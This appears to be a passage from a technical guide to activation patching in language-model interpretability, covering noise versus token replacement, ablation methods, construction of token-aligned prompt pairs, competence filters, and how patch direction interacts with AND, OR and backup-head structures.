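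They also checked whether the result depended on the kind of noise. Much weaker noise left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure anything. Uniform noise, and noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller effects that were still large enough for tracing. Also corrupting the token after the subject changed the pattern little. But all these checks used noise, so they can't show what would happen with a real token.

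Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They patched MLPs at the last token of the subject, several adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across the different numbers of layers they patched together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

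This gap may arise partly because noise removes more information than swapping the subject does. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple changes the city, but the subject is still a landmark. Noise hides that too, along with everything else about the subject, so restoring a clean activation must recover more information. If so, the peak under noise would be real, but it would reflect how the model processes the whole subject, not just the property that determines the city.

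Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peaks under noise are illusory, and noise does not always give the sharper peaks. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, replacing the two numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise to them. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. The peaks also depend on how many layers are patched at once. With one MLP layer at a time, neither method produced a strong peak for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, so the original finding is about groups of neighbouring layers.

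For finding circuits of attention heads, adding noise did worse than replacing tokens on some tasks and about as well on others. One task asks GPT-2 small to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda replaced "45" with "01" and, using the logit difference, detected five heads, four of which earlier work had also found. With noise they detected only two of those four, along with several other heads. On IOI with S2 corrupted, the same metric gave the same list of heads for both methods, except that noise also correctly detected 3.0, a duplicate token head.

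### What noise does inside the model

Noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings is large. If the entries of an embedding vary around zero with standard deviation σ, adding independent noise of 3σ gives entries with a standard deviation of

√(σ² + (3σ)²) = √10 · σ ≈ 3.2σ.

The corrupted vector is therefore about three times as long as a real embedding, and most of it is noise. It doesn't correspond to any word, so training wouldn't have taught the model how to process it. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution, meaning they lie outside the range the model normally handles.

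Zhang and Nanda found three signs that this affects the IOI circuit. The first is head 0.10, which helps on clean prompts by attending from S2 to S1 and signalling that the name is repeated. Under noise it appears harmful, because it counts as a negative head on two of their three metrics and has a small negative effect on the third, logit difference. This never happened with token replacement.

Head 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, and its attention to S1 largely disappears. The patch restores the head's clean output, so this lost attention alone doesn't explain the negative score. The later layers probably respond to that output differently when the rest of the vector at S2 is noise. The negative score may therefore reflect the damaged run rather than what the head does on ordinary text.

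The second sign is in the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, their attention to IO averages 0.58. With token replacement, they behave the same way, except that they attend to the other name, which is now the right answer. With noise, their attention is 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1. Noise thus splits their attention between the two names, which rarely happens on ordinary IOI sentences.

For the third test, Zhang and Nanda restored the information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, which should repair the answer. With token replacement, this recovered 104% of the gap in logit difference. With noise, it recovered only 49%, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal, evidently because some of the corruption reaches them by other routes.

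Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. All three tests concern one task in one small model, and they do not show that off-distribution activations caused the differences in factual recall or arithmetic. A name mover's split attention could be a reasonable response to missing information, so it is not by itself a malfunction. The failed restoration is stronger evidence, because supplying the missing information does not bring back the normal behaviour.

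Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible and considering noise when no similar token fits. Replacement also gives the corrupted prompt its own answer, which is needed to compute the logit difference. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" does not point to "Rome" or any other alternative answer, so they had to take the second answer from the matching replacement prompt.

### Averages and samples from other prompts

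A researcher can also replace a component's activation directly instead of corrupting the input. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from one prompt drawn at random from such a set. Neither method needs a hand-written partner for each clean prompt, but the reference set determines what information each method removes.

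Wang and colleagues note that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps information that is constant. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of ordinary IOI sentences. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average would still contain the information that a name is repeated.

Suppose, for example, that a head's output contains three pieces of information: the position of the repeated name (+1 for first, −1 for second, 0 if no name is repeated), whether any name is repeated (1 or 0), and the name itself. In the IOI reference set, the repeated name comes first in half of the sentences.

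| Replacement activation | Position | Repetition | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over IOI sentences | 0 | 1 | a blend |
| One random IOI sentence | +1 or −1 | 1 | one other name |
| Average over three-name sentences | 0 | 0 | a blend |
| One random three-name sentence | 0 | 0 | one other name |

The average over IOI sentences encodes that a name is repeated but not its position, a combination that no real sentence produces. Averages can therefore be off-distribution too, though less so than noise. A single sample is always a value the component takes on real text, but half of random IOI sentences have the same position as the original. If only position mattered, resampling would change nothing in those cases, and the mean effect would be half that of deliberately reversing the position. Samples also bring in specific wrong information, such as another name, so the researcher has to average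 the effects over many draws.

The reference prompts should match the clean prompts in every respect except the one being studied. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average activation for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Averaging over all the templates would have removed some of the grammatical information too. Substituting an activation from an arbitrary web page would remove even more, including the topic, the style and perhaps the fact that the sentence is about people. The result would be almost as hard to interpret as the result of zeroing the component.

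Replacing all three names in an IOI sentence and patching from the result is a form of resampling that keeps the template fixed. Minimal pairs keep more of the prompt fixed, so they are better for finding out what information a component carries. Averaged or sampled activations are useful for switching off many components at once.

### Unnatural mixtures from valid prompts

Token replacement guarantees that the clean and corrupted runs are both natural, but the patched run mixes the two. Suppose a researcher patches a name mover's output from the clean run into the run on "John and Mary … Mary". The residual stream at the last token now contains S-inhibition signals against "Mary" from the corrupted prompt and a copy of "Mary" from the clean one. Each is normal by itself, but the model may never produce both in an unpatched run.

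Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a simple geometric case why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that all natural activations have two coordinates and lie inside a circle of radius *r* around zero. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

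√(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*,

which is outside the circle. They prove that some combination of this kind falls outside for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. So patching single coordinates will produce unnatural activations if a researcher tries enough pairs, even when every prompt is valid.

This divergence is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on the later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a toy network they constructed, adding the average difference between two classes to the two examples of the second class switched the decision to the first class, as intended. For one of the examples, however, the decision switched only because a unit that was zero on every natural input had become active.

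Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real models for three kinds of intervention: adding average differences, reconstructing activations from learned features, and swapping directions selected by a training procedure. All three moved activations further from the natural range than ordinary variation does. Grant and colleagues did not measure the patching of whole heads, and they stress that divergence does not by itself make a result wrong. *reward-lens* overstates their work when it cites it as showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, because the harmful cases they present are constructed examples.

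In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often the harmful case arises. They planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. This let them develop a check that needs no planted pathway. The check forces the activations of neurons in later layers back into their range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears.

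They then applied the check to the unmodified models, using pairs that differed in one factor, such as the number or gender of the subject. When they replaced the whole residual stream at one position, no successful patch relied mainly on neurons outside their normal range. This is the best available evidence that ordinary patching between minimal pairs is usually safe from this problem, but the check covers only MLP neurons at the last position. It also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the kind of mixture that patching single heads seems most likely to create.

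Trained interventions are riskier than ordinary patches because training searches for any change that gives the right answer, whereas an ordinary patch copies what the other prompt produced. Liu and Chen also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap between two runs. They trained it on models with planted pathways whose activity left the normal range, and on the gender task 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways.

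Liu and Chen found that measuring how far a patched activation is from the usual ones is not a reliable guard against these problems. On the gender task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway. Those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

The warning in *reward-lens* also has too low a threshold for high-dimensional activations. It flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2, a distance measured in standard deviations that accounts for correlations. For normally distributed activations with *d* dimensions, the typical distance is about √*d*. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 8 and trigger the warning.

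Vaidyanathan and colleagues, cited by Liu and Chen, found that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Minimal pairs should help keep this distance small, because an edit that changes one factor will usually move activations less than one that changes the whole sentence. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations and repeating the interventions in different contexts.

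### When no matching prompt exists

Some prompts have no natural partner. The subject may be a name with an unusual number of tokens, or the model may not have learned about any similar entity. If the researcher can collect other sentences with the same structure, mean or resample ablation is a good first choice, since the replacement values come from real text. But these methods don't isolate one factor, because everything that varies across those sentences changes together.

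Adding noise requires only the original prompt, and researchers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Meng and colleagues' method, with the same noise scale of three standard deviations, to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In four models, it finds an early region at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs, and a late region at the answer position, dominated by attention. This extends the original finding to new models, but it can't show whether the early region would stand out as clearly if the subject were replaced with another real subject.

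Anyone using noise should average over several draws, try more than one strength, and check that the main result also appears with noise matched to real embeddings. It also helps to run both noise and replacement on the prompts that have a partner. If the two methods give different results, the noise results for the remaining prompts are less reliable.

The logit lens needs no corrupted run. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through a run, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues used it on prompts where the models miscounted letters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the final layer shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and the MLP in that layer shifted another 8%. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final MLP caused almost all of the suppression, about 7.5%. Activation patching had shown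 only faint signs of this suppression.

The difference makes sense if these components push towards the same answer whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1", and patching can't detect a component that favours "1" equally for every word and letter. The logit lens can, because it doesn't compare two prompts. It shows that the correct count becomes less favoured in the final layer. But it only reads activations, so it can't show which property of the input causes this or whether the answer would change if that layer behaved differently. It also assumes that the output step can decode activations from earlier layers, which is less certain for layers further from the end.

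## Writing pairs that line up token by token and that the model can solve

Patching usually copies an activation from one position in the clean run to the same position in the corrupted run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. The model also has to solve both prompts. If it doesn't reliably choose "are" after "The books on the table", there is no agreement behaviour to trace.

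A researcher can build a set of pairs for subject-verb agreement in nine steps:

1. Write a template that stops just before the verb, such as "The [noun] on the [second noun]".
2. List the fillers for each slot, such as "book" and "books" or "cup" and "cups" for the first noun, and "table" or "shelf" for the second.
3. Put each filler in the template and run it through the model's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.
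4. Keep a noun only if its singular and plural have the same number of tokens.
5. Generate both prompts from the same fillers, changing only the number of the first noun: "The book on the table" and "The books on the table".
6. Assign the answer tokens, here the singular and plural verb forms.
7. Run the model on every prompt without patching anything.
8. Remove the pairs that the model gets wrong.
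9. Set aside some nouns and at least one template until it is time to test the circuit.

Step 3 uses the whole template because GPT-2's tokeniser attaches each space to the word after it. The word "book" is therefore a different token in mid-sentence than at the start of a text, and a word that is one token after a space may split into several without it. The answers also include the leading space, so scoring "is" instead of " is" after "table" would measure the wrong token.

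The researcher can use only "is" and "are" as the answers, or compare the total probability of a singular set ("is", "was", "has") with that of a plural set ("are", "were", "have"). With sets, the result depends less on any single verb, but each form in one set needs its counterpart in the other. If the singular set included "was" and the plural set lacked "were", a component that favours the past tense would seem to favour the singular. The prompt can also continue without a verb, as in "The book on the table in the hall", so the combined probability of the two sets is worth checking.

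The second noun should be the same in both prompts of a pair, with the singular "table" in half the pairs and the plural "tables" in the other half. A model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will complete both the clean prompt "The book on the table" and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table" with "is". Only the first completion is correct, so a filter that checks both prompts will remove this pair, while one that checks only the clean prompt will keep it.

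### When a word splits into two tokens

Suppose the tokeniser keeps "atlas" whole but splits "atlases" into "atlas" and "es":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The | atlas | on | the | table | |
| Corrupted | The | atlas | es | on | the | table |

A patch at position 3 puts the activation for "on" where the corrupted run has "es", and every later patch is also off by one. The model predicts the verb at "table", but a patch from that position overwrites "the" in the corrupted run. If the code pads the shorter prompt to match the longer one, it may run without an error, so the researcher should print both token lists side by side before patching.

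Lining up the prompts from the end would match "on" with "on", but GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, so the patch would also carry over the information that "on" was the third token instead of the fourth.

A noun that has two tokens in both the singular and the plural still lines up within its own pair. But it causes trouble when the researcher averages over pairs, because position 3 is "on" in some pairs and the last token of a noun in others.

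The simplest remedy is to exclude words that don't fit. For their arithmetic prompts, Zhang and Nanda drew numbers from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because larger numbers split into several tokens. Such limits do little harm in arithmetic, but in ordinary language they tilt the dataset towards short, common words, because rare words are more likely to split.

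Requiring aligned tokens can also exclude whole kinds of edit. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied prompts that language models still answer correctly after part of the text is damaged. They deleted words, replaced words, shuffled the letters inside words and inserted irrelevant sentences. In pretrained models, they patched only the prompts with replaced words or shuffled letters, because patching needs aligned tokens. Deletion was one of the two most destructive edits, so their patching results leave out some of the hardest cases. Shuffling a word's letters can also change its number of tokens, so those prompts still need to be checked for alignment.

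Choosing replacements with the same number of tokens keeps more of the data. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from examples in the prompt, such as countries followed by their capitals. Its corrupted prompts replaced the words in the examples with random ones but kept the number of tokens in each item, and the study treated all the tokens of an item as one position, so a two-token capital could stay in the dataset.

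Pairs that suit one model may not suit another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". GPT-2 small solved all of them and Llama-3-8B solved none. Llama-3 splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so it has presumably never seen a year split into two two-digit tokens. After "17" it produces whitespace. This failure comes from the format of the prompt and doesn't show whether the model can compare years.

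### Aligning words by their role

Haklay and colleagues also developed a way to combine pairs of different lengths. Their dataset schema divides every prompt into the same labelled spans in the same order. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, although "Black Plague" is longer. For IOI sentences that name the indirect object first, their hand-written schema has nine spans: the opening word, IO, "and", S1, the word after S1, the first action, S2, the second action and the final "to".

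The method scores each edge between individual tokens, using a version of EAP that also covers the attention edges from one position to another. It then adds up the scores of all token-level edges that link the same two spans, and averages over the *N* prompts:

span-level score = (1/*N*) × Σ over prompts (sum of the matching token-level scores).

The researcher selects a circuit from these span-level edges. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, the method converts each of its edges back into the corresponding token-level edges.

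A schema aligns different pairs with each other, so a pair with one-token nouns can be averaged with a pair whose nouns both have two tokens. It doesn't align the two prompts within a pair. Each token-level score still uses the difference between two activations at the same position, so "atlas" and "atlases" remain a bad match.

EAP and similar methods commonly add up an edge's scores over all positions instead. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, the scores cancel and the edge looks unimportant. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small twice, once allowing this cancellation and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Lists made with a single ranking method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

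Circuits that distinguished token positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that did not. This held for the year task in GPT-2 small, for IOI in both models, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Faithfulness here mainly means how often the circuit gives the same next token as the full model. Part of the reduction follows from the definitions, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include an edge at every position even if the model uses it at only one. Still, the smaller circuits show where in the sentence each connection matters.

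The boundaries of the spans also affect the circuit. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write schemas for the year task. Claude first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and the resulting circuit was less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. When they marked the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's answer, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does, and the circuit was about as faithful as the human schema's. Adding up scores inside a span also brings back some of the cancellation that the method is meant to avoid. If one half of "Black Plague" scores +0.3 and the other −0.3, the span scores zero.

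Because the spans must come in a fixed order, IOI sentences that start with IO need a different schema from those that start with S1. A joint schema would have to put both names in one span, which would mix their signals. In their letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues pooled positions more coarsely, into three groups: before, at and after the edited word or letter. They also weighted each score by its own size, so one score of 0.4 and three of 0 average to 0.4 instead of 0.1. This keeps a strong effect from disappearing in the average, but it hides how many positions contributed.

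### Where the pairs come from

Templates give the most control, and a program can fill in more than nouns. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) generated puzzles made of facts and rules, with single letters as the premises. To study how a model selects a rule, their program replaces the condition of a rule that the solution uses with a premise that does not occur elsewhere, so the model has to choose differently. The program saves the position of each change so the researchers know where to patch. If it changes a fact that also appears in a later list of known facts, it updates the list too. For pairs that differ in the search strategy used in the worked examples, the program keeps the clean and corrupted reasoning the same length. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that results on such artificial text may not carry over to free-form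 reasoning.

Linguistic corpora cover constructions that a researcher might not think of. BLiMP, a large English dataset for testing grammar, pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. Patching works better with two acceptable prompts that call for different continuations, so the researcher often has to cut the sentences short and rewrite one of them. CausalGym, a benchmark for interpretability methods, already pairs prompts that have different correct next tokens. The researcher still has to run pairs from either source through the tokeniser of the model under study to check that they line up.

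A researcher can also make pairs by matching prompts from existing data. Zhang and Nanda took their 145 pairs of factual prompts from two datasets that Meng and colleagues compiled. Both prompts in a pair are real questions with their own answers, so a researcher can patch activations from either one into the other. But the subjects of the two prompts usually differ in more than the answer.

Zhang and Nanda describe GPT-2 XL as 49.0% accurate on these prompts, but their appendix gives 49.0% as the average probability of the correct token. These measures differ because a model that gives the correct token a probability of 49% on every prompt could still always rank it first. The average logit difference was 6.85, which corresponds to the correct answer being more than 900 times as likely as the other prompt's answer. So the model separates the two answers well, even though much of its probability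 goes to other words.

Language models can write more varied pairs than templates can, but their output needs checking. A program can compare token counts and look for unintended changes, and a person can confirm the answers. Haklay and colleagues' results with model-written schemas suggest how uneven the raw output can be. In three runs on the same IOI data, the language model divided 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts into valid spans. Agreement between the best runs and a person's labelling averaged between 81.5% and 100%, depending on the dataset, so a division can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

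### Listing the possible answers in the prompt

After "Rome is the capital of", a model may continue with "the" or with a description of the city instead of "Italy". Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by adding the same instruction to both prompts of each pair. After "Rome is the capital of" or "Paris is the capital of", they asked the model to respond with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown".

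But the list also adds a reading task, because the model can look for the option that fits Rome and copy it instead of producing "Italy" from memory alone. Patching will then find components that compare and copy options as well as those that recall the fact. In more than 3,700 examples in Li and colleagues' training data for Llama-3.1-8B, patching at option tokens changed the answer. They chose the sample to balance changed and unchanged answers, so this count doesn't measure how often such patches change the answer, but these cases show that option tokens can carry information that affects the output.

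Putting the list before the city could hide this reading from patching, but the model could still do it. Components at the option tokens would score zero because the prompts would be identical up to that point, yet later heads could still copy from those tokens. A better check is to run the same pairs without the list, at least where the model can answer unaided. If a head matters only when the list is present, it probably helps read the options.

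### Keeping only the prompts the model solves

A competence filter removes prompts on which the model fails. The simplest kind requires the correct token to rank first. Zhang and Nanda applied it to 200 arithmetic prompts, and Haklay and colleagues applied it to IOI. Llama-3-8B solved 71.7% of the IOI sentences that name the indirect object first, so the circuit they found describes how the model handles that 71.7%. On the other 28.3%, the same components might be too weak, or the model might use different ones.

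Other filters use the logit difference. Datta and colleagues scored each prompt as the logit of the correct letter count minus the mean logit of the two most likely wrong answers. They kept a pair if the score was above 0 on the clean prompt and fell by more than 0.5 on the corrupted prompt, where the clean prompt's answer still counted as correct. The second threshold also prevents division by a very small gap between the two scores.

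Passing these thresholds doesn't show that a model can count. The Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1" instead of counting. Imagine a model that cannot count and always prefers "1". Its score for "1" averages 2 but varies randomly between prompts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two prompts then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

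The score falls by more than 0.5 in about 24% of pairs, so nearly a quarter of the pairs whose clean answer is 1 would pass, and patching them would trace random variation.

Checking how many pairs show a rise in the score of more than 0.5 would reveal the problem, because in this example such rises are as common as the falls. If the model were counting, falls would be much more common, since "1" should become less likely when it is no longer correct.

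Filtering can also unbalance a dataset. If a model nearly always answers "1", most of the clean prompts that pass the filter will have 1 as their answer, even if the researcher generated equal numbers for each count. In the agreement example, suppose the researcher writes 100 pairs with "table" and 100 with "tables", and the plural noun misleads the model more often, so 95 of the "table" pairs pass but only 60 of the "tables" pairs do. The dataset now has more singular second nouns than plural ones. Keeping a first noun only if it passes with both "table" and "tables" restores the balance and leaves the same first nouns in each half.

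The filter should keep prompts on which the model shows the behaviour under study, even if that behaviour is a mistake. In their gender-bias test, Haklay and colleagues used sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The correct reading is that "she" is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the nurse in 64.8% of such prompts. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts with this error, to find the components behind the biased answer.

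Choosing easy tasks leaves fewer prompts to filter out, but it is also a form of selection. Bakalova and colleagues chose five tasks on which Gemma-2 2B was 88% to 100% accurate, so their results cover tasks the model does well. It helps to report how many prompts passed the filter and to run the finished circuit on some that failed. If the circuit also reproduces the model's wrong answers, its components probably operate on those prompts too.

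The held-out pairs should contain new sentence frames as well as new words. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, but their IOI sentences all came from the same 15 templates, so their test shows that the circuit works with new word combinations in familiar templates. Bakalova and colleagues took the final question in each prompt from a separate list of words, so it could not also appear among the prompt's examples. That prevents simple copying but reserves no data for testing the circuit. The researcher should also apply the same competence filter to the held-out pairs. Otherwise, the circuit may do worse on them only because the model does.

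## Choosing the patch direction and the answers to compare

A researcher who has a set of valid pairs still has to decide which run to patch and how to score the output. Both choices affect which components are included in the circuit. On the same pair, a component can score 1 when patching in one direction and 0 in the other.

### AND and OR structures

Suppose component C reads two earlier components, A and B, and the model's answer depends only on C. All three are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. Noising A puts a 0 into the clean run, where B is still 1. Denoising A puts a 1 into the corrupted run, where B is still 0. The table gives the value of C when it needs both inputs (AND) and when either is enough (OR).

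| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching only A or only B leaves one input on and the other off, so C ends at 0 in the AND structure and 1 in the OR structure. The patch direction changes only C's starting value, which is 1 for noising and 0 for denoising. In the AND structure, noising A or B therefore breaks the behaviour, while denoising either one restores nothing. In the OR structure, noising A or B has no effect, while denoising either one restores the behaviour completely. In both structures, noising C breaks the behaviour and denoising C restores it.

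Heimersheim and Nanda use the same example and reach the same conclusions, but they twice write "denoising" instead of "noising" when they describe noising the OR circuit. The patch direction matters less when contributions add up. If C is the average of A and B, every patched run gives 0.5, so A and B each score 0.5 in either direction.

Whether a structure is AND or OR also depends on which prompt the researcher treats as clean. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only if A and B are both on, and otherwise answers "John". This is an AND structure for "Mary" but an OR structure for "John", since switching off either component is enough to produce "John". Some researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results, as Nanda did to cancel GPT-2's bias towards "John". A and B then each score 0.5 whether the structure is AND or OR, so it helps to look at the two orders separately before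 averaging.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified edges by comparing a circuit found by noising with one of about the same size found by denoising. They assigned edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to additive gates. The sizes have to match because a much larger noising circuit would include additive edges that the smaller denoising circuit left out, and the method would misclassify these as AND edges.

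To test the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence because noising had already failed to select those edges. The sources of the edges are more informative, since the OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

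Search algorithms can find part of an OR structure even by noising. ACDC removes edges one at a time and leaves out any whose removal changes nothing. If it tests the edge from A first, it drops that edge because B is still on, then keeps the edge from B because A is gone. If it starts with B, it keeps the edge from A instead, so the circuit depends partly on search order. With 1,000 edges on IOI, two ACDC circuits from different random seeds differed by about 22 more edges on average when the search used noising alone than when it used both directions. EAP should find neither edge if it takes its gradient in the clean run, because a small change in A has no effect while B is on.

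A high faithfulness score does not rule out such omissions, because one edge of an OR structure is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that circuits combining both directions were about as faithful as circuits from noising alone, but more complete, meaning that removing them from the model did more damage.

### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then raises the logit for "Prize", but only if both words are present there. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

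Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest replacing one word at a time, which gives the prompts "X Peace" and "Nobel Y". The table shows the effects each patch would have, with the noising effect first and the denoising effect second.

| Patched component | Both words replaced | "X Peace" | "Nobel Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the first word | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Embedding of the second word | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
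| Head | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuron | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

When both words change, noising finds all four components, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation contains the result of everything before it, so restoring it brings back "Prize" even though both words and the head are still corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the earlier components are irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

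The same difference appears when the researcher patches connections. Denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron together restores the answer, because the head then computes its clean output by itself. To preserve the answer while noising everything else, the researcher must also keep a third connection clean, the one from the head to the neuron.

With "X Peace" or "Nobel Y" as the corrupted prompt, patching in either direction gives the same result. One input of the AND is on in both runs, so changing the other is enough to switch the neuron on or off. These partial corruptions also show which word each component depends on, since the head responds to a change in "Nobel" but not in "Peace". Each pair misses part of the circuit, so the researcher needs both.

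A narrower pair can therefore let denoising detect AND structures that it would otherwise miss. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that narrow prompt changes raise the sensitivity of denoising, which is usually low, and lower that of noising, which is usually high.

An OR structure needs a different fix. If either "Nobel" or "Peace" were enough to produce "Prize", replacing one word would not change the answer, so the researcher would have no difference to measure. They would have to remove "Peace" from both prompts and compare "Nobel Y" with "X Y". Only "Nobel" could then produce the answer, and patching in either direction would find its embedding and the head.

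### Components that take over for others

Some components become active only when others fail. In IOI, if a researcher removes a name mover, heads that had contributed little start to copy the indirect object. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup heads.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced a whole layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They compared how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original top answer before and after the replacement.

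Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 70% as compensation by backup components, but the figure also includes weaker suppression by the MLPs. At layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from the MLPs. The figure is also for whole layers, so researchers can't use it to estimate the compensation for a single head.

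Wang and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but removing them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

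A backup head that is idle on the clean prompt behaves differently from a second component that is always on, so Heimersheim and Nanda's suggestion to think of backup heads as OR gates is only partly right. For example, component A might normally produce the answer, while backup B switches on only if the prompt calls for the answer and A is off.

| Run | Prompt calls for the answer | A | B | Model gives the answer |
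|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A and B together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising shows the full effect of A, as it would in an OR structure. Noising understates that effect because the backup, B, compensates for A, although with 70% compensation A would still score 0.3. B is off in both the clean and the corrupted run, so patching it alone changes nothing in either direction. To find B, the researcher has to remove A and search again. Mueller notes that this makes backups easier to find than other redundant components, because the researcher can start from A.

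Another pair would reveal B only if, on its clean prompt, A stays off and B performs A's function. There may be no such prompt. McGrath and colleagues point out that this kind of removal never happens in normal use, so the compensation may never be needed on ordinary text.

### Duplicate causes and broken chains

Backup heads are an example of what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had not. Mueller distinguishes this from overdetermination, where two sufficient causes act at once. For example, if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

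Two neurons could each drive a later component close to its maximum, so that removing one makes little difference. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the scores of country names. If every prompt in the dataset contains both kinds of term, noising either neuron alone changes little. A better pair would leave the political terms out of both prompts and change the geographical terms between them, which should reveal the first neuron.

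No prompt pair can separate two components that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Denoising can still find both, because each is enough to restore the answer. Mueller therefore recommends patching in both directions and keeping a component if either removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour.

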